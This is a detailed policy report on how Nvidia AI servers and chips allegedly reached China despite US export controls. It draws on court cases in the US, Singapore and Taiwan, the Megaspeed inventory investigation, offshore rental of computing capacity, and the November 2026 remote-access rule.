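Setting up a company in Hong Kong can take as little as 48 hours. A foreigner who lives elsewhere can be its only owner and director. A government that wants to list the company must first find it and gather evidence. By then, the owner may have switched to another company.

The Iranian firm Pishtazan Kavosh Gostar Boshra (PKGB) buys drone and missile parts. The US sanctioned PKGB in 2019 and its Hong Kong front companies in February 2024. *Treasury Targets Covert Iranian UAV Procurement Network* (US Treasury, February 2025) describes how PKGB rebuilt its procurement network with new companies within a year.

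The Treasury says that two of the listed front companies, Advantage and Duling, kept operating behind an unlisted company called Yonghongan. Duling bought millions of dollars' worth of aircraft parts, naming Yonghongan as the purchaser. Advantage also obtained thousands of small servomotors by naming another unlisted company, Tianle, as the buyer.

StateWatch's data suggest that the same problem exists in trade with Russia. About 38% of the 55 companies were founded after the invasion began. By the time of the 2025 analysis, 17 were on a sanctions list, most of them older firms. About 90% of the companies founded in 2023, and all of those founded in 2024, were still unlisted. StateWatch does not separate shipments made before a listing from those made after it, so the figures understate the effect of listings if some firms stopped trading once listed.

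Buyers can also keep importing through companies that are on one sanctions list but not another. The Russian company Morion makes oscillators, which keep electronic circuits in time, and Conflict Armament Research (CAR) has found them in several types of missile. After the US sanctioned Morion in October 2024 and the EU followed in February 2025, it kept importing components through a company in China. The US had also sanctioned the Chinese company, but the EU had not when CAR examined the case in 2025.

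A replacement company has no trading history to show a cautious supplier, and it still needs a bank that will accept its business. Hong Kong's largest banks refused payments from Russia in 2024 after the US threatened to cut off foreign banks that financed Russia's arms industry. A new company name may get past a supplier's sanctions check within days, but it does not help if the bank refuses the payment because of where the money comes from.

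## Court cases on AI servers sent through Southeast Asia and Taiwan

Criminal cases are the most detailed public evidence on how AI servers reach China, because prosecutors have to prove who ordered the goods, what they knew and where the goods went, and the defence can challenge every step. The US Treasury, by contrast, can name a front company without proving anything to a judge. Since early 2025, prosecutors in the US, Singapore and Taiwan have brought at least eight such cases.

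Most of the allegations in these cases have yet to be tested in court. In the US, a criminal complaint rests on an investigator's sworn statement of enough facts to justify an arrest. An indictment is a formal accusation by a grand jury, which normally hears only the prosecution's side. A fact counts as admitted when a defendant admits it in a guilty plea, and as decided when a court finds it proven.

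### The Super Micro allegations

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's processors. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder who sat on the company's board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The prosecutors did not charge the company.

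The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call only Company-1, to order servers as if the company would use them itself. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the US, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 from there. A logistics firm then put them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

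According to the Department of Justice, Company-1 paid $2.5 billion for servers in 2024 and 2025. News reports often give that figure as the value of the diverted technology. Prosecutors specifically say that servers worth at least $510 million went to China, all between late April and mid-May 2025. Much of the rest may have gone there too, but prosecutors don't give a figure for it in the announcement.

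Purchases in those few weeks made up a fifth of the two-year total. The buyers may have been rushing to buy before the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing requirements were due to apply to exporters on 15 May 2025.

### Which checks failed

The sale began with a written declaration by Company-1 that it was the end user. A supplier normally checks such a statement against what it knows of the customer, which assumes that the supplier wants to know the truth. Here, two of the managers best placed to check had allegedly arranged the orders themselves and helped prepare the false records. There was probably no official to catch a false declaration either, because exports of these servers to much of Southeast Asia did not need a US licence at the time.

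Super Micro's compliance team became suspicious and, as Company-1's purchases grew, put holds on shipments and began audits, according to a summary of the indictment in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted, and the team lacked the power to stop a board member's deal. An outside commentator who told Fortune (2026) that the compliance function had apparently not detected the scheme was therefore only partly right.

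The auditors also checked whether Company-1 had somewhere to run the servers. They need a lot of electricity and cooling, so a customer with thousands of them and no data centre would stand out. Chang allegedly helped to produce false lease agreements that showed enough space. Visiting the building would have been a better test than relying on a lease, which is another paper declaration.

In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team recorded a physical count of 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say that the units on display were non-working replicas and that the real ones had already gone to China. They also say that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor. KION, a California broadcaster that carried CNN's report on the indictment, reports that one auditor was off-site, enjoying entertainment that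 Company-1 paid for, while Sun supplied photos and videos of the replicas. The auditor therefore relied on images from the people under audit, and those images did not show whether the servers were real.

Even an honest count might have covered only part of the purchases. Servers in two other US cases cost about $230,000 and $280,000 each. At those prices, 2,107 servers would be worth $480–590 million, far less than $2.5 billion. The comparison is rough because the newest models cost more and Company-1 may have bought some of its servers after August.

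Serial numbers should have been harder to fake, because an inspector can compare them with the maker's sales records. In December 2025, the Commerce Department planned to inspect Company-1's servers. Prosecutors say a warehouse camera recorded Sun and another broker moving serial-number stickers onto replicas the day before the inspection. Sun then allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at Company-1's law firm. Switching on a sample of servers and reading the serial numbers stored in the hardware would have exposed the replicas, which did not work.

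The Department of Justice calls this an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say whether the inspectors were convinced. Charges followed three months later.

### What Willy Sun admitted

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026, according to the court docket cited in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026). *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) lists four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The March indictment did not include the obstruction count. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November and reports that it requires Sun to provide information and testify if prosecutors ask. The court is to sentence Sun on 8 September 2027.

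By pleading guilty, Sun admitted taking part in the conspiracy, but the plea does not bind the other defendants. Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. A jury may have to decide whether he knew where the servers were going, possibly after hearing Sun testify. Chang is still at large, and prosecutors say he lives in Taiwan.

China Economic Review dates the start of the scheme to around October 2023, while the Department of Justice and Freifeld say it began in 2024. The conspiracy may have started before the purchases that prosecutors counted.

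Super Micro's chief executive, Charles Liang, says the accused deceived the company. The compliance team's holds support his account, but a company whose managers can lift such holds bears some responsibility for the result. Super Micro had also broken export rules before this case (Fortune, 2026). Its independent directors have opened their own investigation.

### The Houston network

In the Houston case, BIS special agent Tyler Fox swore an affidavit based on an undercover operation, export records and the suspects' messages. According to Fox (2025), in *Criminal Complaint*, a Hong Kong logistics company and its partners had been buying Nvidia hardware through American intermediaries since at least November 2023. Fox says the intermediaries told suppliers that the goods were for US customers or for places such as Taiwan and Thailand, to which exports needed no licence.

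One intermediary was a Houston-area company that Fox does not name. It bought at least $60 million of H100 and H200 processors from a single US supplier between October 2024 and May 2025, partly with money from China. Some of the processors went through Singapore and Malaysia.

The description matches Hao Global, a company in Missouri City, Texas. According to *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026), the company exported or tried to export $160 million worth of chips. Hao Global and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025. The local US attorney described the company as a shell with "virtually no assets or resources", yet it could order tens of millions of dollars' worth of processors.

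Export declarations did not stop the trade. US exporters must file an electronic declaration for any shipment worth $2,500 or more. For two months from March 2025, a New York shipping company falsely declared goods as adapters that needed no licence. Agents searched the database only in May, after a source told them about a warehouse. The false entries were useful as evidence, but nobody spotted them in time to stop the shipments.

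Agents interviewed the source, a representative of a US logistics company, on 10 May 2025. Two days later, an undercover agent visited the company's New Jersey warehouse and saw workers cover Nvidia's labels with labels for an apparently invented brand. BIS detained about $30.3 million of equipment, including 91 boards that each held eight H200 processors.

When the goods disappeared, the buyers first assumed that the undercover agent had stolen them, not that the government was involved. One buyer offered $1 million for their return if a team could inspect them first. Six inspectors opened every box and checked the contents against a list before the buyers sent the money. Engineers had also tested earlier shipments before they left the country. The buyers evidently worried about theft and fraud, and by Fox's account their inspections were more thorough than the August 2025 audit of Company-1.

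The affidavit also allows a rough estimate of losses. The detained goods amount to 19% of Hao Global's $160 million if they are included in that figure, or 16% of the combined total if they are not. A loss of that size would raise the average cost of each processor that arrived by about a fifth, before any markup. But the network had other suppliers whose sales are unknown, so its overall loss rate was probably lower.

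### Disputes over evidence

Fox's complaint was against Benlin Yuan, who ran a Virginia technology company with a parent in Beijing. Fox says Yuan joined the conspiracy on 21 May 2025, when the agents already had the goods. Yuan allegedly arranged the inspectors and discussed a false story for BIS. The accusations cover the attempt to recover the shipment and a separate batch of processors, but not the network's first 18 months.

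A change in US policy complicated the case. Hours after the Department of Justice announced the charges in December 2025, President Trump decided to let approved Chinese customers buy H200s. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) reports that defence lawyers argued that records of Trump's deliberations might help prove their client's innocence. In June 2026, Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over White House communications and postponed the trial of two men.

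Prosecutors replied that nobody had a licence for these exports in 2025. This is the stronger argument, because a later policy change does not make an earlier unlicensed shipment legal. Hoyt soon withdrew the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). A jury may still wonder how dangerous the exports were if the president approved similar ones within months.

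EconoTimes reports that a judge excluded key evidence in one of five US cases, but does not identify the case or the evidence. Such a ruling can badly damage an export prosecution, because the crime usually depends on what the defendant knew, and proof of that tends to come from messages, seized devices and statements to agents. Even if a prosecution fails for this reason, the servers may have reached China.

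### Other US cases

In November 2025, the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology to China* announced charges against two US citizens and two Chinese nationals. The case involved Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, that was supposedly in the property business but had never completed a deal, according to prosecutors. Dennis reports that the group exported 400 A100 processors through Malaysia and Thailand, and that agents stopped another 50 H200s. The group received $3.89 million from China. A typical server holds eight processors, so 400 would fill only 50 servers, which makes the operation small compared with Super Micro's alleged one.

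In August 2025, the Department of Justice announced the arrest of Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who ran ALX Solutions near Los Angeles, and accused them of exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips to China. Manufacturing Digital's *Two Charged With Exporting NVIDIA AI Chips to China* describes three years of exports that included H100s and the RTX 4090, a gaming card powerful enough to need a licence for China. ALX shipped to Singapore and Malaysia but received payments from Hong Kong, a mismatch that banks treat as a warning sign. According to PC Gamer, prosecutors count at least 20 shipments before December 2024 and say at least one carried a false label.

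Another case near Los Angeles is much larger. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) accuses Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer, of using false papers and third countries to hide the servers' destination. Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) reports that the servers allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, and that EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. In one deal, Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy over a thousand servers.

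Shipping companies normally carry servers for other people rather than buy them, so payment from one is odd. But the export papers gave officials little reason to intervene. EconoTimes describes a Los Angeles case, apparently this one, in which the documents looked valid when the goods left and the stated destinations needed no licence. Many such sales would now need a licence under the rule that took effect in November 2026.

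An FBI official said Lui had sold the technology to the Chinese government. If prosecutors prove this, it will matter a great deal, because most of these cases reveal little about who uses the servers in China.

The last US case concerns an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (March 2026) alleges that Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English sought the servers from a California company and planned to send them to China through Thailand. The charge is conspiracy, which does not require the servers to have arrived, so the $170 million is the value of the order, not of confirmed deliveries.

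### Why Singapore charges fraud

Singapore's case began with an anonymous tip-off. In February 2025, prosecutors charged three men over purchases of servers. In April 2026, they also charged the chief financial officer of the Aperia Group, a local technology business. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that on 1 July 2026 the police announced charges against three Aperia companies and a fourth company, Luxuriate Your Life. A further charge in November 2026 concerns 917 servers.

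Between November 2023 and February 2025, the Aperia executives allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user. The controller of Luxuriate Your Life allegedly told Super Micro that it would keep the servers and lease them out. Investigators have preliminarily found that Dell and Super Micro servers went to Singapore companies and then to Malaysia. They said the servers most likely contained items under US export controls.

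Singapore enforces only its own laws, so breaching US rules is not in itself a crime there, but lying to a supplier to obtain goods can be. To prove fraud, prosecutors have to show that the defendants knowingly made false statements about the end user. They do not have to trace a server to China or establish which processors were inside it, which can be difficult when the servers were sent on to Malaysia.

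Relying on fraud charges also limits what Singapore can punish. If a dealer sells servers without asking who will use them, the buyer may never have to lie, so the sale could break US law without giving Singapore a fraud to prosecute. A conviction would establish that the defendants had lied to suppliers, but it would not establish that the servers had reached China.

Police have barred the owner from disposing of a bungalow valued at about S$55 million, seized about S$1 million from bank accounts, and brought money-laundering charges. Two of the executives allegedly received about S$1.2 million each in their personal accounts, most of it from criminal conduct.

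### Taiwan's indictment

Taiwan's prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia worker, on 24 August 2026 over illegal exports of Super Micro AI servers to China, according to CNA's *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026). As in the New York case, prosecutors suspect someone inside the supply chain of involvement.

EconoTimes reports that the indictment covers 130 servers with B300 processors, 74 of which allegedly entered China. This is the only one of the eight cases with public counts of both the servers involved and those that arrived. If the buyer paid for all 130 and lost the other 56, each server that arrived cost 1.76 times the purchase price, before any markup. But the 56 may have been awaiting shipment, or the buyer may not have paid for them yet, so the loss could be much lower.

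B300 servers were among the most powerful that Nvidia's customers could buy, and they had been on the market for at most about a year when prosecutors filed charges. Regardless of what happened to the other 56, the case shows that the Taiwan route could supply new hardware within months of its release.

### The cases compared

| Case | Route to China | Hardware | Value | First shipment to discovery | How discovered | Status |
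| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Super Micro | US, Taiwan, Southeast Asia | Servers with B200, H100 or H200 processors | $2.5bn sold; at least $510m allegedly diverted | About 2 years | Unclear; audits and an inspection came before the charges | Sun guilty; Liaw pleads not guilty; Chang at large |
| Hao Global (Houston) | US, partly Singapore and Malaysia | H100, H200 | $160m, including attempts | 7 months; 18 for the wider network | Logistics firm's representative told agents about a warehouse | Company and owner guilty; trial of two others postponed in June 2026 |
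| EarthMade (Los Angeles) | US, Malaysia, Singapore | GPU servers | Over $300m | Up to 3 years, to indictment | Unclear | Lui arrested October 2026 |
| ALX Solutions (Los Angeles) | US, Singapore, Malaysia | H100, RTX 4090 | Tens of millions of dollars | Up to 3 years, to arrest | Unclear | Two arrested August 2025 |
| Janford Realtor (Tampa) | US, Malaysia, Thailand | 400 A100; agents stopped 50 H200 | $3.89m in payments | Unclear | Unclear | Four charged November 2025 |
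| Zheng, Kelly and English | US, Thailand (planned) | 750 servers sought | About $170m | Unclear | Unclear | Three charged March 2026 |
| Aperia and others (Singapore) | Singapore, Malaysia; final destination unproven | Dell, Super Micro and Asus servers; 917 in one charge | Unclear | Up to 15 months | Anonymous tip-off | Four people and four companies charged |
| Taiwan | Taiwan | 130 B300 servers, 74 of which arrived | Unclear | About a year at most | Unclear | Nine charged August 2026 |

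The values measure different things, so they should not be added together. Dennis's $974 million total for four of the cases combines servers that allegedly reached China, chips that defendants exported or tried to export, and payments to a front company. The total is a fair indication of how much money the prosecutions involve, but not of how much hardware reached China.

### How long the schemes ran

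The schemes with known dates lasted between seven months and about three years. Some of these periods overstate how long the schemes went undetected, because they end with an arrest or indictment, and investigators usually know about a scheme well before then. In Houston, agents detained the goods in May 2025 but did not file the complaint against Yuan until the end of November.

Court cases cover only the schemes that investigators catch, which creates a larger error in the other direction. Suppose ten schemes start on the same day, and investigators catch four after one year while the other six are still running after three. An estimate based on court records would put the average length at one year, although the average for all ten would already be 2.2 years. Loss rates have the same problem, because a network that has never lost a shipment may never appear in an indictment.

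The court record is better evidence of what scale of smuggling is possible. Hao Global handled $160 million of chips in about seven months, an average of about $23 million a month. Company-1's purchases averaged roughly $100 million a month over two years, although prosecutors have not said how much of that went to China. If the allegations are true, a Chinese buyer could get thousands of servers, enough to train large models.

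The two investigations whose origins are known both began with tips, one from a logistics company's representative in the US and one from an anonymous informant in Singapore. No public account credits a customs officer in a hub with the discovery. The risk of being caught is therefore hard for a buyer to predict, because it depends more on whether a warehouse worker, colleague or rival reports the scheme than on how many containers officials open.

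Discovering a scheme also does little about servers that have already been delivered, and a scheme may supply its customers for two years before arrests end it. US agents can seize equipment in New Jersey but not in Shenzhen, and none of the cases describes the recovery of a server from China.

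## Data centres in Southeast Asia: missing chips and rented computing

Smugglers take on much of their risk when they send servers out of Southeast Asia. A buyer who uses the processors there avoids that risk, and until November 2026 the purchase was often lawful. The largest known buyer is Megaspeed, a Singapore company with a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. US officials suspect that some of Megaspeed's processors went to China. The company denies wrongdoing, and nobody has published a full count of where the processors are.

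### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a repost of a New York Times investigation. In less than three years it became the largest buyer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. Malaysian and Indonesian customs records show it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, for $4.6 billion, or about $34,000 each. These figures come from a Bloomberg investigation summarised in Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025). More than half of the processors were Blackwells, Nvidia's latest generation, according to Thairath Online.

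Reuters later reviewed internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion. According to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), that total includes deposits, loans and overlapping deals, so it greatly overstates the value of the hardware. The equipment orders are a better guide to that value. Speedmatrix placed some of its largest orders with Aivres Systems, a Californian server maker.

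| Order | Price | Price per unit | Implied processors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 249 GB300 modules (Blackwell) | $804m | $3.2m | 17,928 |
| 2,362 H100 servers | $578m | $245,000 | 18,896 |
| 2,248 H200 servers | $547m | $243,000 | 17,984 |
| 1,088 H100 servers | $265m | $244,000 | 8,704 |
| 818 H200 servers | about $199m | $243,000 | 6,544 |

The last column assumes eight processors per server and 72 per GB300 module, the number in Nvidia's standard GB300 rack. On those assumptions, the five orders total about 70,000 processors, half the number in the customs records, and the average price is about $34,000 in both. The two sources therefore support each other, although Reuters could not establish which orders the suppliers filled.

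The servers cost about as much as those in the US court cases, which sold for roughly $230,000 and $280,000. A buyer inside the hub apparently paid the ordinary price, even when buying thousands of servers at a time.

### Who paid for the hardware, and who owns the company

Much of the money came from Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, which rents computing from Megaspeed through a Singapore subsidiary called Apex Enterprise Solutions. In March 2025, Megaspeed recorded refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems. Both work out at about $3.45 million per unit, roughly the price of a rack of 72 Blackwells, so Apex was in effect advancing the purchase price.

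Some of the rentals also match particular orders. One agreement entitles Apex to another 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity for $1.1 billion. That is exactly 180 petaflops for each of the 249 GB300 modules that Speedmatrix ordered in July 2025, which is the capacity of a 72-processor GB300 rack in 16-bit arithmetic. Another agreement covers 2,248 modules, the same number as the larger H200 order. Speedmatrix probably bought these machines for Alibaba's use. That gave it a reason to keep them running in Southeast Asia, so it is less likely to have shipped these particular machines to China.

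But the same match raises a different legal problem, because in 2023 the US tightened its rules on restricted chips that someone else acquires on behalf of Chinese firms (AsiaOne, *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier*, 2026). If a Chinese company pays for the racks and uses all of their capacity, a prosecutor could argue that the Malaysian company was the owner in name only. Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

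Ownership also matters because the 2023 rules require a licence for advanced chips that go to a company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the chips stay in Malaysia. Nvidia has said that Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders, but C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, found a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. This is a weak claim, but it is significant that specialists with corporate records could not settle who owns a company that had spent billions of dollars on controlled hardware.

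Megaspeed's marketing added to the suspicion. In 2024 it sent investors a presentation in Mandarin that described a large Nvidia cluster in "a specific area" without naming the place. Investigators then identified a Chinese company that used the same branding and was advertising jobs working on restricted Nvidia processors near a site in Shanghai. The shared branding suggests a connection, but it does not show whose processors were at the site or how they got there.

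### What the gap between the counts proves

Megaspeed imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked Megaspeed's data centres, according to the Bloomberg report linked in Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. The difference was largest for Blackwells, which made up more than half of the 136,000 chips imported. Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand of these, out of at least 68,000.

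This proves that most of the Blackwells were not in the data centres Nvidia visited at the time of its visits, but not that they had left Malaysia or Indonesia. The simplest innocent explanation is that they were in storage. Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect, so it may have bought processors long before it had anywhere to put them.

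Megaspeed's data-centre contracts fit this explanation. A rack of 72 Blackwells draws roughly 130 kilowatts, so 68,000 Blackwells would need over 120 megawatts. Megaspeed did not agree to take 96 megawatts from the Malaysian operator YTL until May 2025, and a proposed deal for another 100 megawatts had delivery dates in 2026. It had other leases, but many of the chips could easily have arrived before there was enough power for them.

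Nvidia says it also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware there had not gone to China, but it declined to say whether the number in storage matched the number missing from the data centres. In December 2025 it said it had identified "substantially" all of the products, again without giving a count.

The customs total could also be too high. Megaspeed's affiliates trade with each other, and one internal agreement covers 200 H200 servers. If such servers moved from Malaysia to Indonesia, both countries would record them as imports, and the total would count them twice. Double counting could explain a gap of a few thousand processors but probably not one of 60,000.

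The longer the chips have been in the region, the less convincing storage is as an explanation. Most of the 60,000 Blackwells had been there for over six months when Bloomberg published its figures, and Alibaba had already paid deposits for Blackwell capacity. At the GB300 price of about $45,000 per processor, the chips would be worth $2.7 billion. A company can store hardware while it waits for a building, but leaving this much idle for that long would have been extremely expensive.

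There is also evidence that Blackwell chips travel from Malaysia to China. The Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte traced a 72-chip system found in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia, according to Radar Digital's *Gigabyte traces Blackwell chips from China to Malaysia* (2026). Someone had used the system as collateral for a loan of about $14 million, more than four times what Speedmatrix paid for a GB300 module. Either the lender held other security, or such a system is worth far more in Shanghai than in Malaysia.

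A single rack is weak evidence of what happened to tens of thousands of processors. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted processors that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth $13.4 million, about 0.3% of the value of Megaspeed's imports. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the trade, since it counted only chips explicitly named in the records. Still, if the missing Blackwells went to China, the flow would have to be over a hundred times as large as the one C4ADS documented.

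Inspectors could resolve most of the doubt about missing chips by checking the serial numbers stored in the processors, if they covered warehouses as well as data centres and made repeat visits without notice. A visual count would not be enough, because it could include replicas like those alleged in the Super Micro case.

### Two years of investigations

The US Commerce Department's own monitoring turned up suspicious activity, and the department opened its investigation in 2024, before Megaspeed made most of its purchases. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) summarises a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments on what happened next. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sale" list, and US and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The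 Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation.

Nvidia's decision not to sell does not seem to have cut off supply. Speedmatrix ordered 249 GB300 modules in July 2025, a month after the decision, and customs records show that another batch of Blackwells arrived in November. The seller of the modules was Aivres, which has ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the US blacklisted in 2023. Nvidia sells most of its data centre processors through other companies, so its refusal stops a customer only if those companies refuse too. In December 2026, Nvidia said it was completing its checks on Aivres and did not plan to sell to it.

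Singapore's police questioned Megaspeed's founder and restricted her travel. Singapore also asked the US for help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). US help matters because even a hub that enforces only its own laws needs evidence about what foreign suppliers were told.

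In late October 2026, the New York Times reported that US officials suspected a former Megaspeed executive of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies this, and Reuters could not verify it. Further reports said the Justice Department was investigating Megaspeed for diverting chips to China. On 11 November, senators wrote to the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department asking them to preserve their records (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). According to the letter, Megaspeed's purchases since June 2024 total more than $4.8 billion.

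Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that the Treasury, State and Defense departments had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on an export-control list, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The Commerce Department, which decides such listings, added Megaspeed and Apex to the list on 23 November, about two years after it opened the investigation. It cited a risk of diversion to unauthorised users and did not need to show that any processor had reached China.

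Malaysia has also become more cautious. In late 2025 its trade ministry saw no clear evidence of violations. Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026) reports that on 13 November 2026 the ministry said it had not "cleared" Megaspeed or Speedmatrix and was working with customs to find out whether anyone had re-exported the chips unlawfully. Tan's *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (2026) reports that the ministry also described its earlier visits to data centres that Speedmatrix occupied as routine monitoring. The visits are therefore poor evidence that all the hardware was there.

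Megaspeed has hired outside lawyers for an internal inquiry, and says the executive at the centre of the reports left in August 2025. Although the company commissioned the inquiry itself, it could still be useful if the lawyers publish a reconciled inventory. By early December 2026, US prosecutors had announced no charges against Megaspeed, and the records Reuters reviewed do not show hardware reaching China.

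### What Nvidia knew

In December 2025 Nvidia told Tom's Hardware (*Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*, 2025) that repeated visits to Megaspeed had found a lawful cloud service and "no evidence of diversion". Nvidia did not mention in that statement that it had put Megaspeed on its no-sale list six months earlier. The listing does not contradict the statement, since a supplier may stop selling as a precaution once officials start asking questions. But investors and lawmakers who read only the statement would have got the wrong impression of how Nvidia was treating Megaspeed.

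Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said for years he was certain that nobody was smuggling the company's chips to China, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026). House lawmakers questioned him for more than 11 hours on 1 December 2026, and *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he admitted some chips had ended up in China but said Nvidia had not known.

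Two days later he went further, telling the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), Huang says he believes Nvidia never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that it thought was sending them on to China or would do so. He also says he did not think Megaspeed was doing this. His defence is narrow because it leaves out sales by server makers and distributors, through which most of the hardware reaches its users. It also addresses only belief, while the legal test counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge too.

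The dispute therefore depends on what Nvidia had been told and when. A Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to the company. The May 2025 request for sales records, which is already public, shows that Nvidia knew by then that officials were looking at Megaspeed, though perhaps not why. The Attorney General has said that prosecutors found no evidence of a crime by Nvidia or Huang, according to Kagi News' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip contracts amid export probe* (2026). Nvidia has nevertheless received a subpoena in the investigation.

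Huang also pointed to Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service, as a tool against smuggling. Nvidia says that a small program on each host machine sends data to its cloud and that a cryptographic check verifies the processors' integrity. This could help an honest operator prove where its hardware is, but it is much less useful against smugglers, because a dishonest operator can leave the program off and uninstalled processors send no data.

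### Why Chinese firms could rent abroad

Export controls apply when goods cross a border or pass to a new owner or user. When engineers in Hangzhou log in to a server in Malaysia, the server does not move or change owners. For most of the period since 2022, a Chinese company could therefore rent processors that it was not allowed to import. Some US officials and politicians saw this as a loophole. Nvidia said in 2025 that the rules permitted overseas clouds "by design", and argued that the US would otherwise lose Asian customers to foreign competitors.

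BIS now takes a stricter view even of past arrangements. In its November 2026 rule, it makes several assertions, which Morrison Foerster calls "contestable", about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. Whether a given rental was lawful may depend on details such as who ordered the hardware and who paid for it.

No public source gives the total amount of computing that Chinese firms rent abroad. The best single figure is for Alibaba, whose Apex unit paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for capacity in Southeast Asia. That sum would cover about 1,200 racks, or nearly 88,000 Blackwell chips, at the $3.45 million per rack that Apex deposited with Megaspeed. The true number could be much lower if some of the money was for older processors, buildings or electricity.

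Tencent, another large Chinese technology company, rents processors from Datasection in Japan, according to MEXC. Chinese firms used more than 2,300 Blackwell chips through offshore rentals, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

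For a company that wants to train a model, renting computing power has clear advantages over smuggling chips. The provider handles repairs, the chips can be new, and the customer pays close to the ordinary commercial price. But the provider or a government can end the service. Datasection's contracts usually run for three years, but it can cancel them if the rules tighten.

### The remote-access rule

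The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass a bill extending export controls to cloud computing. BIS then issued a rule. Since 19 November 2026, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to Chinese companies. The rule applies worldwide. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, including Hong Kong and Macau. Companies from other countries under a US arms embargo are treated the same way.

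The BIS requirement applies to the hardware, not to remote access, so a Malaysian data centre that rents its existing servers to a Chinese company does not export anything. But the rule also covers a later change of use, so an operator that bought its servers for a local bank cannot simply switch them to a large Chinese customer. The rule applies to foreign-made servers however small their share of US content.

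"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. A B200, a Blackwell processor, performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 2,250 × 16 = 36,000.

| Processor | TPP each | Smallest number above 12,000,000 | Eight-processor servers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 15,800 | 760 | 95 |
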